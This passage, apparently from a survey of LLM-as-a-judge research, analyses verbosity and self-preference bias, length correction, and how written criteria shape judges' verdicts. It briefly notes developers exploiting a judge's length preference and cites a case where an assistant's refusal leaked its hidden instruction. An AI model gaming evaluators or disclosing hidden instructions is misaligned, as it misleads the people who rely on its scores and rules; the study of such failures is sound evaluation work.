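The same problem arises when a judge favours its own writing (self-preference). Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, note that measuring this bias first requires defining "unjustly favoring", because the preference may be justified. Researchers have used human votes, answer keys and other models' verdicts as the standard, and the choice affects how much bias they find.

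### Padding and truncation

In the weighted model, verbosity bias is a weight on length itself, in addition to the weights on detail and other qualities that extra words can bring. Longer responses usually contain more content, so researchers test for this bias with pairs in which the longer response doesn't.

Soumik used a language model to expand short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. Soumik's score is the share of pairs on which the judge picked the longer response minus the share on which it picked the shorter one. It runs from −1 to +1, and a judge that calls every pair a tie scores 0. With 50 pairs, a score of +0.44 means that the judge picked the longer response 22 more times than the shorter one. The split could be 36 to 14 with no ties, or 25 to 3 with 22 ties.

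In a second test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, so that the longer response really was more complete.

| Judge | Padding score, plain prompt | Padding score, step-by-step prompt | Padding score, step-by-step prompt with criteria | Picked the complete answer, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
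| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

The truncation test can't detect verbosity bias by itself, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would get every pair right, but it is useful alongside the padding test. Claude Sonnet 4 picked the complete answer every time but didn't favour padding under the plain prompt, so it probably judged the truncated pairs on completeness.

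The padding scores are rough, since a judge that chose by coin toss on 50 pairs would usually score between about −0.28 and +0.28. Only the scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are therefore clearly different from zero under the plain prompt. The range would be narrower for a judge that called many ties. In 16 of the pairs, the text meant as the expansion was also shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so a judge that picked the unpadded response was counted as choosing the longer one.

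It's also debatable whether the padding was worthless. Soumik treated a tie as the right verdict because the padding added no facts, but a second explanation of the same step might help a beginner. Soumik asked people to compare differently formatted versions of the same answers, but not the padded pairs.

GPT-4o and Claude both moved toward the longer response when the prompt asked for more analysis. The last prompt listed completeness and reasoning depth among its criteria, which a judge could reasonably take as reasons to favour elaboration. But GPT-4o's score rose almost as much when the prompt asked only for step-by-step analysis, so the criteria can't fully explain the shift. Claude's agreement with human raters on MT-Bench also rose under the last prompt, from 58.0% to 69.5%. A developer who chose the prompt with the padding score closest to zero would therefore have missed the prompt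 that agreed best with human raters.

### Removing length with statistics

Developers usually can't rewrite every response they want to judge, so some correct for length afterwards. The best-known method comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. By then, the leaderboard compared each model with GPT-4 Turbo on 805 instructions. Dubois and colleagues fitted a logistic model to the judge's verdicts:

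P(model beats baseline) = σ(q + φ·tanh(ΔL / s) + t).

Here q is the model's general advantage over the baseline, and t adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. ΔL is the difference in length between the two responses, and s is the standard deviation of those differences. The tanh function flattens out, so each additional word matters less when the gap is already large. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the verdicts follow length. After fitting the coefficients, they set ΔL to zero and recalculated the win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's.

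If q and t are zero and φ is 0.6, a response one standard deviation longer than the other response wins 61% of the time, and a response two standard deviations longer wins 64% of the time. Setting ΔL to zero returns both win rates to 50%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. Without the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary responses ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending on the instruction. With it, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for that improvement was only moderately strong (p = 0.07).

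The correction doesn't separate padding from useful detail. The model estimates φ from real responses, where longer ones tend to say more, so φ includes some of the judge's reward for detail. Setting ΔL to zero removes that reward too. If users value thoroughness, the corrected leaderboard will underrate thorough models. Dubois and colleagues chose a standard that treats length as an undesirable influence, and they support that choice with the closer match to the Arena.

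A developer can still raise the corrected score by changing how much a model writes. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), the corrected win rate of one Llama-based model varied from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for. The paper argues that many requests don't make clear how long a response should be, and proposes stating a length limit in the request. The judge then doesn't have to infer what length the user wants.

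### Do people also prefer longer responses?

Human raters often prefer longer responses too. Dubois and colleagues report that AlpacaEval's designers originally left length uncorrected because human raters showed similar preferences in the data the designers examined. In MultiPref, human raters favoured verbose responses almost as strongly as GPT-4-Turbo did. If human votes are the standard, only the difference between the judge's preference and people's counts as bias, and in MultiPref that difference is small.

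That agreement may not hold for other responses. Dubois and colleagues say that once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model developers could exploit the judge's preference for length in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people. Comparing the judge with people on ordinary responses would not reveal, for example, that both prefer 200 words to 100 but only the judge prefers 800 to 400.

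People's preference for length could also be a mistake. A rater who skims may take a long response for a careful one, and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena visitors may focus on surface features. If the standard is what helps the user, people and model judges could share the same bias, and their agreement wouldn't reveal it.

### One standard for writing and judging

A judge that usually picks its own responses may be right, because it may write better ones. Suppose its response is the better one in 80 of 100 pairs. It picks its own response in 95% of those pairs and in half of the other 20, for a total of 86. Only 10 of the 86 choices are undeserved. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, express this as

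net bias = (1 − a)·u − a·(1 − v),

where a is the share of pairs in which the judge's own response is better, u is how often it picks its own response when that response is worse, and v is how often it does so when its response is better. In the example, the net bias is 0.10 − 0.04 = 0.06. The two kinds of error partly cancel out in this total, so the quantity to examine is u.

The formula assumes that we know which response is better, but for the egg pair we don't. A model that values detail over brevity, both when it writes and when it judges, would write the detailed response and then prefer it. A model with the opposite priorities would write and prefer the short one. Each would pick its own text every time without misjudging either response or knowing who wrote it. On this argument, we should expect self-preference from any model that writes and judges by the same standard.

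Some early evidence fits the argument well. Zheng and colleagues raised the possibility of self-preference in 2023 and called it self-enhancement bias. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, then had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write and compare summaries of news articles. If two judges shared one standard, each one's preference for its own summaries over the other's would add up to 1. The sum was greater than 1 for every pair. The judges therefore disagreed in their own favour, but two judges with different priorities would produce the same result without either making an error.

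Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found a similar preference in image captioning. They had 12 models that process images and text score their own and one another's captions. After they rescaled the scores to remove differences in the judges' leniency, every model rated its own captions higher than the average judge did. Some models from the same family also favoured each other's captions, which Koyama and colleagues suggest may come from shared components and training data. Shared training could plausibly give related models similar standards.

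*Beyond the Surface* (2025) also compares a judge with other models, using GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as "gold" judges. It finds that response style and the judge's post-training data both influence self-preference. But the gold judges also favor some qualities over others, so a difference between a judge's verdicts and theirs could reflect either a bias or a different standard.

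### Recognition or familiarity?

The one-standard argument doesn't require a judge to recognise its own text, but Panickssery and colleagues suspected that recognition plays a part in a model's preference for its own writing. They found that GPT-4 could distinguish its summaries from those of other models and people with 73.5% accuracy. After they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 500 examples of this task, both exceeded 90% accuracy, and the versions that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly.

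Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference. The preference may instead come from the training, which taught the models to pick their own summary from a pair. They may have kept doing this when asked which summary was better.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges simply favour familiar text. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds each token of a text predictable:

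perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)).

Perplexity is 2 if a model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of 0.1. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model. Most of the open models in the study favoured responses with lower perplexity, and four of the six did so more strongly than people did. At a given perplexity, most judges were about as likely to pick another model's response as their own, which supports the one-standard argument.

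Wataoka and colleagues also measured GPT-4's bias toward its own responses, using human votes as the standard. GPT-4 agreed with the voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its response, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. The difference, 0.52, is the paper's measure of the bias.

A judge with no self-preference could score even higher. Suppose GPT-4's response is better in 95% of pairs and each human vote has a 10% chance of being wrong. People will then vote for the other response in 14% of all pairs, but that vote will be correct in only 4.5% of all pairs. A judge that always identified the better response would agree with people 99% of the time when they voted for GPT-4's response and 32% of the time when they voted against it, a difference of 0.67. The example is realistic, because people preferred GPT-4's response in 88% of the pairs that Wataoka and colleagues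 counted, close to the 86% here. The 0.52 is therefore weak evidence of self-preference.

Later studies suggest that familiarity is only part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) compared answers in different languages and found that a judge's preferences correlated only weakly to moderately with differences in perplexity (about −0.3 to −0.4). The judge still favoured English when perplexity was equal. When Pombal and colleagues looked only at the responses each judge found most predictable, self-preference remained on a coding benchmark. Whether the judge identified a response as its own made a larger difference there. But the responses a model recognises may also be the ones that best reflect how it usually solves problems, including its usual mistakes.

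### When one answer is wrong

Questions with answer keys are a harder test of the one-standard argument, because different priorities can justify choosing either egg response but not choosing a wrong answer to a math problem over a right one.

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and code. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, and when they preferred their own answers, they were usually correct. When exactly one of two mathematics answers was right and Qwen2.5-72B picked its own, it was correct about 97% of the time.

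But Qwen2.5-72B still picked its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was the wrong one. The two figures are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. For example, if its answer was right in 96 of 100 such pairs, and it picked its own answer in all 96 and in three of the other four, 97% of those 99 choices would be correct.

These choices are errors, but they may not depend on who wrote the answer. A model that makes a mistake when solving a problem may make the same mistake when judging it, and would then accept anyone's answer containing that mistake. Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. A judge that favours its own work should vote for its own wrong answer more often than for the substitute. On open-ended tasks, they used responses that other models had judged worse.

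| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse response | Excess over its vote for the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 points |
| Llama 3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, code | 15.3% | +0.5 points |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Qwen2.5-72B's starting figure is lower than Chen and colleagues' 86%, probably because Roytburg and colleagues averaged vote probabilities instead of counting final verdicts. Subtracting the votes for the substitutes removed about 90% of the apparent self-preference across their 37,448 comparisons. GPT-4's preference reversed on news summaries, the task Panickssery and colleagues used.

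The remaining 10% is hard to explain by a single standard. A judge that is wrong about the answer should accept the same wrong answer from any model, yet some large judges still favoured their own version. The results were similar when the researchers used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. The judges may have rated their own reasoning as more persuasive, but the samples are small, and the Qwen2.5-72B figure is based on only 20 questions.

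Longer reasoning doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first. Roytburg and colleagues, who used substitutes as the baseline, found mixed effects, including more self-preference in some Qwen models.

### Rubrics and shared mistakes

Pombal and colleagues removed the direct comparison altogether. Their judges looked at one response at a time and decided whether it met a specific requirement, such as containing no commas. For the requirements that a response actually failed, the researchers calculated

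ratio = rate at which the judge passes its own failures / rate at which it passes unrelated models' failures.

A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient with both. On IFEval, a benchmark of simple instructions that a program can check, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. Self-preference is therefore small or hard to detect when the requirement leaves little to interpret.

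The ratios were much larger on LiveCodeBench, where the judge had to decide whether code would pass each of a set of tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark failing code as passing when the code was its own as when it came from unrelated models. GPT-5 writes good code, so its errors may be subtler. To account for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the problems by how hard all 12 judges found them. The ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and zero in the easiest.

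The results for related models suggest that a judge's preference for its own work isn't the main cause. GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to pass failing code by GPT-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, as failing code by unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B was about 9 times as likely to pass GPT-5's failing code but only 6 times as likely to pass its own. A judge that favoured its own work should pass its own failing code more often. Subtle errors in the code, or similar misunderstandings in both models, would explain the pattern better. Passing the code is still an error, because the tests show that it fails.

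On HealthBench, which uses requirements written for medical conversations, GPT-5 scored its own responses about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of judges did, after adjusting for its general leniency. Both Llama judges were stricter with their own responses than with other models'. There was no answer key, so the standard was the panel's majority verdict, and GPT-5's extra points may reflect either self-preference or a different view of good medical advice. Measured self-preference was higher for requirements about communication than about accuracy, which fits either explanation.

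### Changing the author's name

The clearest evidence against the one-standard argument comes from an experiment in which only the stated author changed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided differences in writing style by having models choose from existing text. Each of ten models selected 20 story elements from a list of 200, and repeated the task 30 times. The selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made them 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

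The models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence and two other qualities, with the source of each selection hidden. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After accounting for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, Chae and colleagues found no overall self-preference. This analysis left out two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, but a separate analysis of all ten also found no significant effect.

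The one-standard argument doesn't predict this result. If a model chose and judged by the same priorities, it should have rated its own selections higher than other judges did. The scoring criteria may explain why it didn't. Each model chose the elements it found most useful for a story, then scored them on four qualities the researchers had defined. Its own priorities may have mattered less once the prompt supplied others.

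In the second part of the experiment, Chae and colleagues told each judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". They matched the selections for quality, and half the labels were false. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, and the true author made no significant difference. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. For most judges, that label raised scores above the blind ratings, and the "another language model" label lowered scores below them.

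A standard applied to the selection itself can't explain this, since the selection was the same under both labels. The judge also had the whole selection in front of it, so the label probably added little evidence of quality. When Chae and colleagues repeated the test on research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility, so it did more than make the judge lenient.

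Earlier results with author labels were mixed. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on two summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to the summary labeled as their own on one news dataset, but the swap had no clear effect on the other dataset or on Llama 2. Leaderboard prompts normally hide the author's name from the judge, so label effects matter more when a developer asks a model to assess a draft that the conversation identifies as its own.

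## What changes when the prompt states criteria or principles

Developers can state their priorities in the prompt instead of leaving the judge to fill them in. People who favour this remedy agree that "better" is incomplete and that judges complete it in ways nobody chose. They blame the prompt for this, and expect a judge with a written standard to apply it. This works only if the standard is complete enough to settle the verdict and the judge follows it.

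### What each kind of instruction settles

In the egg pair, both responses are correct, but one is short and the other adds facts about altitude, peeling and so on. A developer could add any of these instructions:

| Instruction | Effect on the egg pair |
|---|---|
| A general principle: "Prefer the response that helps the user most" | No winner, because either response might help more |
| A list of criteria: correctness, detail, brevity | No winner, because detail and brevity conflict |
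| A definition: "Detail means information the user asked for" | The short response wins if the extra facts don't count |
| A priority or weights: brevity counts for more than detail | The short response wins |
| Separate verdicts on each criterion, which a program combines using those weights | The short response wins, and the judge doesn't apply the weights |

Definitions change the differences in the weighted sum, and priorities change the weights. If the definition of detail excludes facts about altitude, the difference on detail goes from −1 to 0, and the short response is then ahead on brevity and not behind on any other criterion. A looser definition, such as "anything that could affect the result", leaves the difference at −1, so the criteria still conflict.

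Ranking the criteria by importance decides the egg pair because only two criteria conflict and the differences are the same size, but it doesn't decide every pair. Suppose A is one point ahead on the most important of three criteria and one point behind on each of the other two. With weights of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, A wins by 0.2. With weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, which keep the same ranking, B wins by 0.2. The developer could add that a lower criterion counts only when the responses tie on every higher one. That rule decides every pair except those tied on all criteria, but it lets a trivial lead on the top criterion outweigh any lead elsewhere.

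### One principle or many

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, whose comparison prompts use a written principle instead of just asking which response is better. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) used the same kind of prompt. It gives a few worked examples, followed by the user's question, one principle and two responses labelled (A) and (B), and ends with "The answer is:". The researchers used the probabilities of the two options as soft labels.

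For each prompt, a program draws one principle at random from a short list. Bai and colleagues found that varying the principle produced a more robust reward model than using the same one for every label. The judge sees only one principle at a time, so it never has to weigh one against another, but conflicts between them still affect the labels. Suppose three of four principles lead the judge to give response A a probability of 0.9, and the fourth leads it to give 0.2. Over many draws the average label is 0.725, which weights the principles equally even if no one intended that. If a pair gets only one draw, its label is either 0.9 or 0.2, depending on which principle was drawn.

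Kundu and colleagues tested how specific the principles need to be. For one set of labels, they wrote four principles against each of five traits, including a stated desire for power and a stated desire for self-preservation. For another, they used only general guidance to choose what is best for humanity. They trained a reward model on each set and tested both models on questions with one harmless answer and one risky one. For example, one question asks whether the model would say that it ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its goals, and "Yes" is the risky answer.

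The reward model based on the general principle did almost as well as the one based on specific principles. It also recognised ordinary harmful responses better than a reward model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only large models generalised this well. Kundu and colleagues then trained a language model with the general reward model, and people rated it almost as harmless as one trained with a longer constitution. Longer constitutions still gave finer control over particular harms.

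These results are good evidence that a capable judge can apply a broad principle to cases that nobody listed. They are weaker evidence about how it handles close conflicts, because each test question had an answer that was plainly worse from a safety perspective. A judge can't decide whether a beginner needs to hear about altitude just by wanting what is best for humanity. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a very short constitution leaves important questions of value to an opaque AI model.

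### When agreement hardly moves

Lee and colleagues compared a judge's labels with human preferences when the prompt asked a bare question (the "Base" preamble) and when it stated criteria (the "Detailed" preamble). They used 3,000 to 4,000 pairs for each of three tasks.

| Task | Agreement with people, Base | Agreement with people, Detailed | Fewest verdicts that could have changed | Most verdicts that could have changed |
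|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 76.1% | 77.4% | 1.3% | 46.5% |
| Helpful dialogue | 67.8% | 67.6% | 0.2% | 64.6% |
| Harmless dialogue | 69.4% | 70.1% | 0.7% | 60.5% |

The last two columns follow from the first two. Let g be the share of pairs on which the new prompt makes the judge agree with people where it had disagreed, and l the share on which it does the reverse. Then

change in agreement = g − l, and verdicts changed = g + l.

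On summaries, the judge's agreement with people rose 1.3 points from the Base prompt. That rise is the share of pairs on which the judge gained a match with people (g) minus the share on which it lost one (l). If it lost none, only 1.3% of verdicts changed. But the judge disagreed with people on 23.9% of pairs under the Base prompt, so g could be as high as 23.9% and l as high as 22.6%. Those upper limits are implausible, since every earlier disagreement would have to reverse. Still, we can't tell from the agreement figures alone whether the prompt changed almost no verdicts or changed a tenth of them and gained about as many matches as it lost.

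The 1.3-point gain is also stronger evidence of improvement if fewer verdicts changed. With 3,500 pairs, the gain is more than three standard errors if 5% of verdicts changed, but less than two if 20% did.

For summaries, Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the human annotator had been highly confident. Such pairs probably have the same winner under most sensible standards, so extra instructions were unlikely to change the judge's choice. The human labels also stayed the same when the prompt changed, so agreement would have fallen if detailed criteria had led the judge to apply a better standard than the annotators'.

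Agreement in the high 60s is also weak evidence that a judge applied any criteria. Chen and colleagues found that methods that ignored the quality being judged could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets.

### Counting the changed verdicts

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, counted changed verdicts directly, although their judges assessed single answers instead of pairs. Ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, were given the verified solutions to 600 difficult questions and judged whether one answer to each was correct. The shortest prompt contained a minimal instruction, and the longest added classification principles, a step-by-step procedure and many examples.

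| What the researchers changed | Average change in accuracy | Verdicts changed, all items | Verdicts changed, 47 ambiguous items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of detail in the prompt | 0.4 points | 2.5% | 17.5% |
| Reasoning effort | 0.1 points | 2.0% | 13.5% |
| Judge model | 1.2 points | 4.1% | 36.5% |

The row for reasoning effort is a useful baseline. Effort had no significant effect, so much of the 2.0% of verdicts that changed is probably variation that would appear between any two runs. Extra detail in the prompt changed only about half a percentage point more verdicts than effort did overall, and four points more on the ambiguous items, defined as those on which fewer than 90% of the judge configurations agreed.

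The detailed prompt had a larger effect on the kind of error. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest. At the average accuracy of 96.5%, a judge makes 21 errors on 600 items, of which about 17 would be wrongly accepted answers at the higher leniency and 11 at the lower. Accuracy alone doesn't show this difference, which matters a good deal to anyone using the judge to keep wrong answers out of training data.

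Detailed criteria may well change more verdicts on open-ended pairs than on pairs with a verified solution, which leaves a judge little to decide. Ba and colleagues varied the instructions given to five open-weight judges on 619 comparisons from two benchmarks. The standard instruction was to choose the better or correct response. Under a strict version, a response with any material factual or instruction-following error should lose. Under an "evidence-first" version, the judge should internally check factual support and compliance with the instructions before choosing.

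The strict version adds a rule that can settle some pairs. In one pair, the user asked for an eight-character password and one response gave ten characters, so that response should lose. The rule doesn't help with the egg pair, which contains no errors, or with a pair in which both responses contain an error. The evidence-first version adds a procedure but no guidance on how to weigh what the judge finds. The judges also had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't write out the check.

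Ba and colleagues combined the resulting changes in probability with order effects and signs of uncertainty or disagreement among the judges to produce a risk score. On LLMBar, the panel's majority verdict was wrong for 37.1% of all pairs, but for 23.8% of the half with the lowest risk scores. Sensitivity to the instructions may therefore help to identify doubtful verdicts, although the score also depends on the other signals.

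Rewording a prompt can also change whether a judge gives a verdict at all. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined to answer a quarter of the questions about relevance, while another declined none of the same prompts. Leaving out refusals would hide part of the prompt's effect.

### Policies and mistakes

Written criteria should help most when the judge lacks information about what the developer wants. They should help less when the aim is already clear and the hard part is spotting a mistake. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, found roughly this pattern with small models from the Qwen 3 family. They gave the judges a rubric, meaning a written set of criteria, for each part of RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs in which one response is marked as preferred. They also tested the plain prompt with the model's reasoning switched on. The results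 for the 4-billion-parameter model were:

| Prompt | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| With a rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| Plain, with reasoning on | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

The safety rubrics defined a proper refusal and penalised refusing harmless requests. This gave the judge the developer's refusal policy, which a model can't infer just by reasoning longer. On the reasoning problems, where the judge needed no instruction to prefer correct answers, the rubric added 1.5 points and reasoning added 19.

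The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did slightly worse on safety with the rubric (44.0%) than without it (47.8%), which suggests that a written policy doesn't help a judge that can't apply it. The larger model's small loss on chat also suggests that criteria can hurt performance where a plain prompt already works.

### Criteria that run against the crowd

Most criteria name things that judges already value, so adding them may not reveal whether a judge is following instructions. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) devised a harder test by judging the same pair of responses under opposite criteria. They took subjective requests from Chatbot Arena, each with two responses and a user's vote, and had GPT-4o propose some criteria favoring the first response and others favoring the second. A judge that follows criteria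 should pick the user's choice under one set of criteria and the other response under the opposite set.

| Judge | Accuracy when the criteria favour the user's choice | Accuracy when they favour the other response | Pairs on which the winner must have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 95.7% | 89.3% | at least 85.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.1% | 83.3% | at least 78.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.3% | 85.2% | at least 75.5% |
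| Qwen3-4B | 86.2% | 78.6% | at least 64.8% |
| Qwen3-4B after training on this task | 97.0% | 97.5% | at least 94.5% |

The last column is again calculated from the error rates. GPT-4.1 was wrong on 4.3% of pairs under one set of criteria and 10.7% under the other, so it was right both times on at least 85.0% of pairs, which means it picked opposite winners under the two sets.

This is strong evidence that written criteria can control a verdict. These criteria were written for the pair in question and pointed clearly to one response. Lee and colleagues may have found only small changes in agreement because their criteria were coherence, accuracy and coverage, which any judge would look for in a summary.

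Every judge in the table that was not trained on the task was still less accurate when the criteria opposed the user's vote. Jia and colleagues suggest that the models learned the crowd's preferences in earlier training, and that these preferences interfere with following the instructions. The criteria might also explain some of the gap. GPT-4o had to write criteria favoring each response, and those favoring the less popular one may have fitted it less well. But the gap disappeared when Jia and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model on the task, so the criteria must have contained enough information to identify the intended winner. The trained model could have learned some of GPT-4o's habits in writing criteria, but it did equally well on types of criteria held out of training.

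Conflicting criteria caused more trouble. When the researchers replaced some of the criteria opposing the user's vote with criteria supporting it, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 72.1%. The intended answer was the one favored by more criteria, with every criterion counted equally. A judge that gave one criterion more weight could have disagreed without misunderstanding anything, which is the usual problem with unweighted lists.

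Jia and colleagues also used their trained judge to rank 12 models on 522 requests. DeepSeek-R1 came first and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last when the criterion was in-depth analysis, and they swapped places when it was concise, readable responses. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.83, where −1 is a complete reversal. A leaderboard that doesn't define "better" mixes these preferences in proportions its readers can't see.

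### Replacing the written rule with a familiar one

A judge given a specific rule can instead apply a more general one that resembles it. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a condensed version of a real case. An AI assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal secrets from a particular file and never to mention this rule. When a user asks for a key from the file, the assistant refuses and says that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion is whether the assistant avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answers yes because the assistant kept the key secret, but the correct answer is no because the refusal revealed the rule.

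Here the judge replaced a narrow rule about hidden instructions with a general norm about protecting secrets. The substitution is easy to spot in its explanation, but other explanations can hide one. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that judges' outputs often look coherent and plausible even when wrong, so a judge's mention of a criterion isn't evidence that the judge applied it.

Peng and colleagues measured how often judges get such checks wrong. They had 18 models check 2,458 yes-or-no criteria against research reports and records of coding agents at work. Because satisfied and unsatisfied criteria weren't equally common, they used

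balanced accuracy = (share of satisfied criteria passed + share of unsatisfied criteria failed) / 2,

averaged over several categories. A judge that passes everything scores 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best on the research reports, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on the coding records, with 89.4%. The human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels, which came from settling their disagreements. The best judges were therefore about as reliable as a careful person, though the weaker ones were far behind, especially on coding.

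The errors may still matter if they lean in one direction. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, some judges favoured the response that was ahead on more criteria, even though the prompt prohibited this. If a judge keeps replacing unusual rules with common ones, its verdicts will be least reliable when the developer's standard is unusual.

### Does the verdict follow from the judge's own scores?

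Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, proposed a test that needs no human labels. Their judges compared responses on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict on a five-step scale. If the criteria determine the overall verdict, it should be possible to predict the verdict from the five scores. The researchers fitted

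o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + β₅f₅ + ε,

where o is the overall verdict, each f is a score on one criterion, each β is a fitted weight, and ε is whatever remains unexplained. They measured the fit by

R² = 1 − Σ(o − ô)² / Σ(o − ō)²,

where ô is the predicted verdict and ō is the average verdict. R² is 1 when the scores predict every verdict exactly and 0 when they do no better than always guessing the average. They also fitted a version that included squares and products of the scores, in case the criteria interact, and took the higher R². They call the result schematic adherence.

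| Judge | Schematic adherence (R²) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.10–0.13 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges fail to apply the rubric they are given. A low R² does show that one formula can't reconstruct the overall verdicts from the criterion scores, so a developer can't treat those scores as a full explanation of the verdict.

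But a low R² doesn't show that the judge used a hidden criterion. The prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the kind of request, so a judge that followed it would use different weights for different requests. Suppose a judge decides half the questions entirely by correctness and the other half entirely by style, and that the two scores are unrelated and equally variable. Each verdict follows exactly from a stated criterion, yet the best single set of weights gives each criterion 0.5, and R² is only 0.5. The products and squares wouldn't raise it, because the scores don't show which kind of question the judge was answering.

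The prompt also told judges to choose a tie when uncertain, and the researchers recorded "no preference" whenever their program could not find a verdict in the output. Either could lower R² even if the judges applied no hidden standard. R² could also be lower if most responses in the sample were about equally good, because random variation would then make up more of the differences between verdicts. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) similarly criticizes another of the researchers' statistics, Cronbach's alpha, which depends partly on which responses the judge scored.

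A high R² does not show that a judge followed the rubric. A judge that copied its conciseness score into the overall verdict would get an R² of 1 while ignoring the other four criteria. A judge that formed an overall impression and then gave every criterion a matching score would also get an R² of 1. The second possibility is realistic, since the judges wrote all six scores in one response and most pairs of criteria had rank correlations above 0.93.

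Averaging verdicts can make the criteria look much better at explaining single verdicts than they are. After Feuer and colleagues converted the verdicts into a leaderboard, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the rankings.

A later paper, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026), uses the unexplained variation to measure a judge's bias as √(1 − R²). Its method then compresses the judge's scores and adds random noise to limit the effect of that bias. The measure is about 0.51 for an R² of 0.74 and 0.95 for an R² of 0.10. If some of the unexplained variation comes from the judge sensibly adjusting the weights to each request, the method penalises the judge for following the prompt.

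### Judging one criterion at a time

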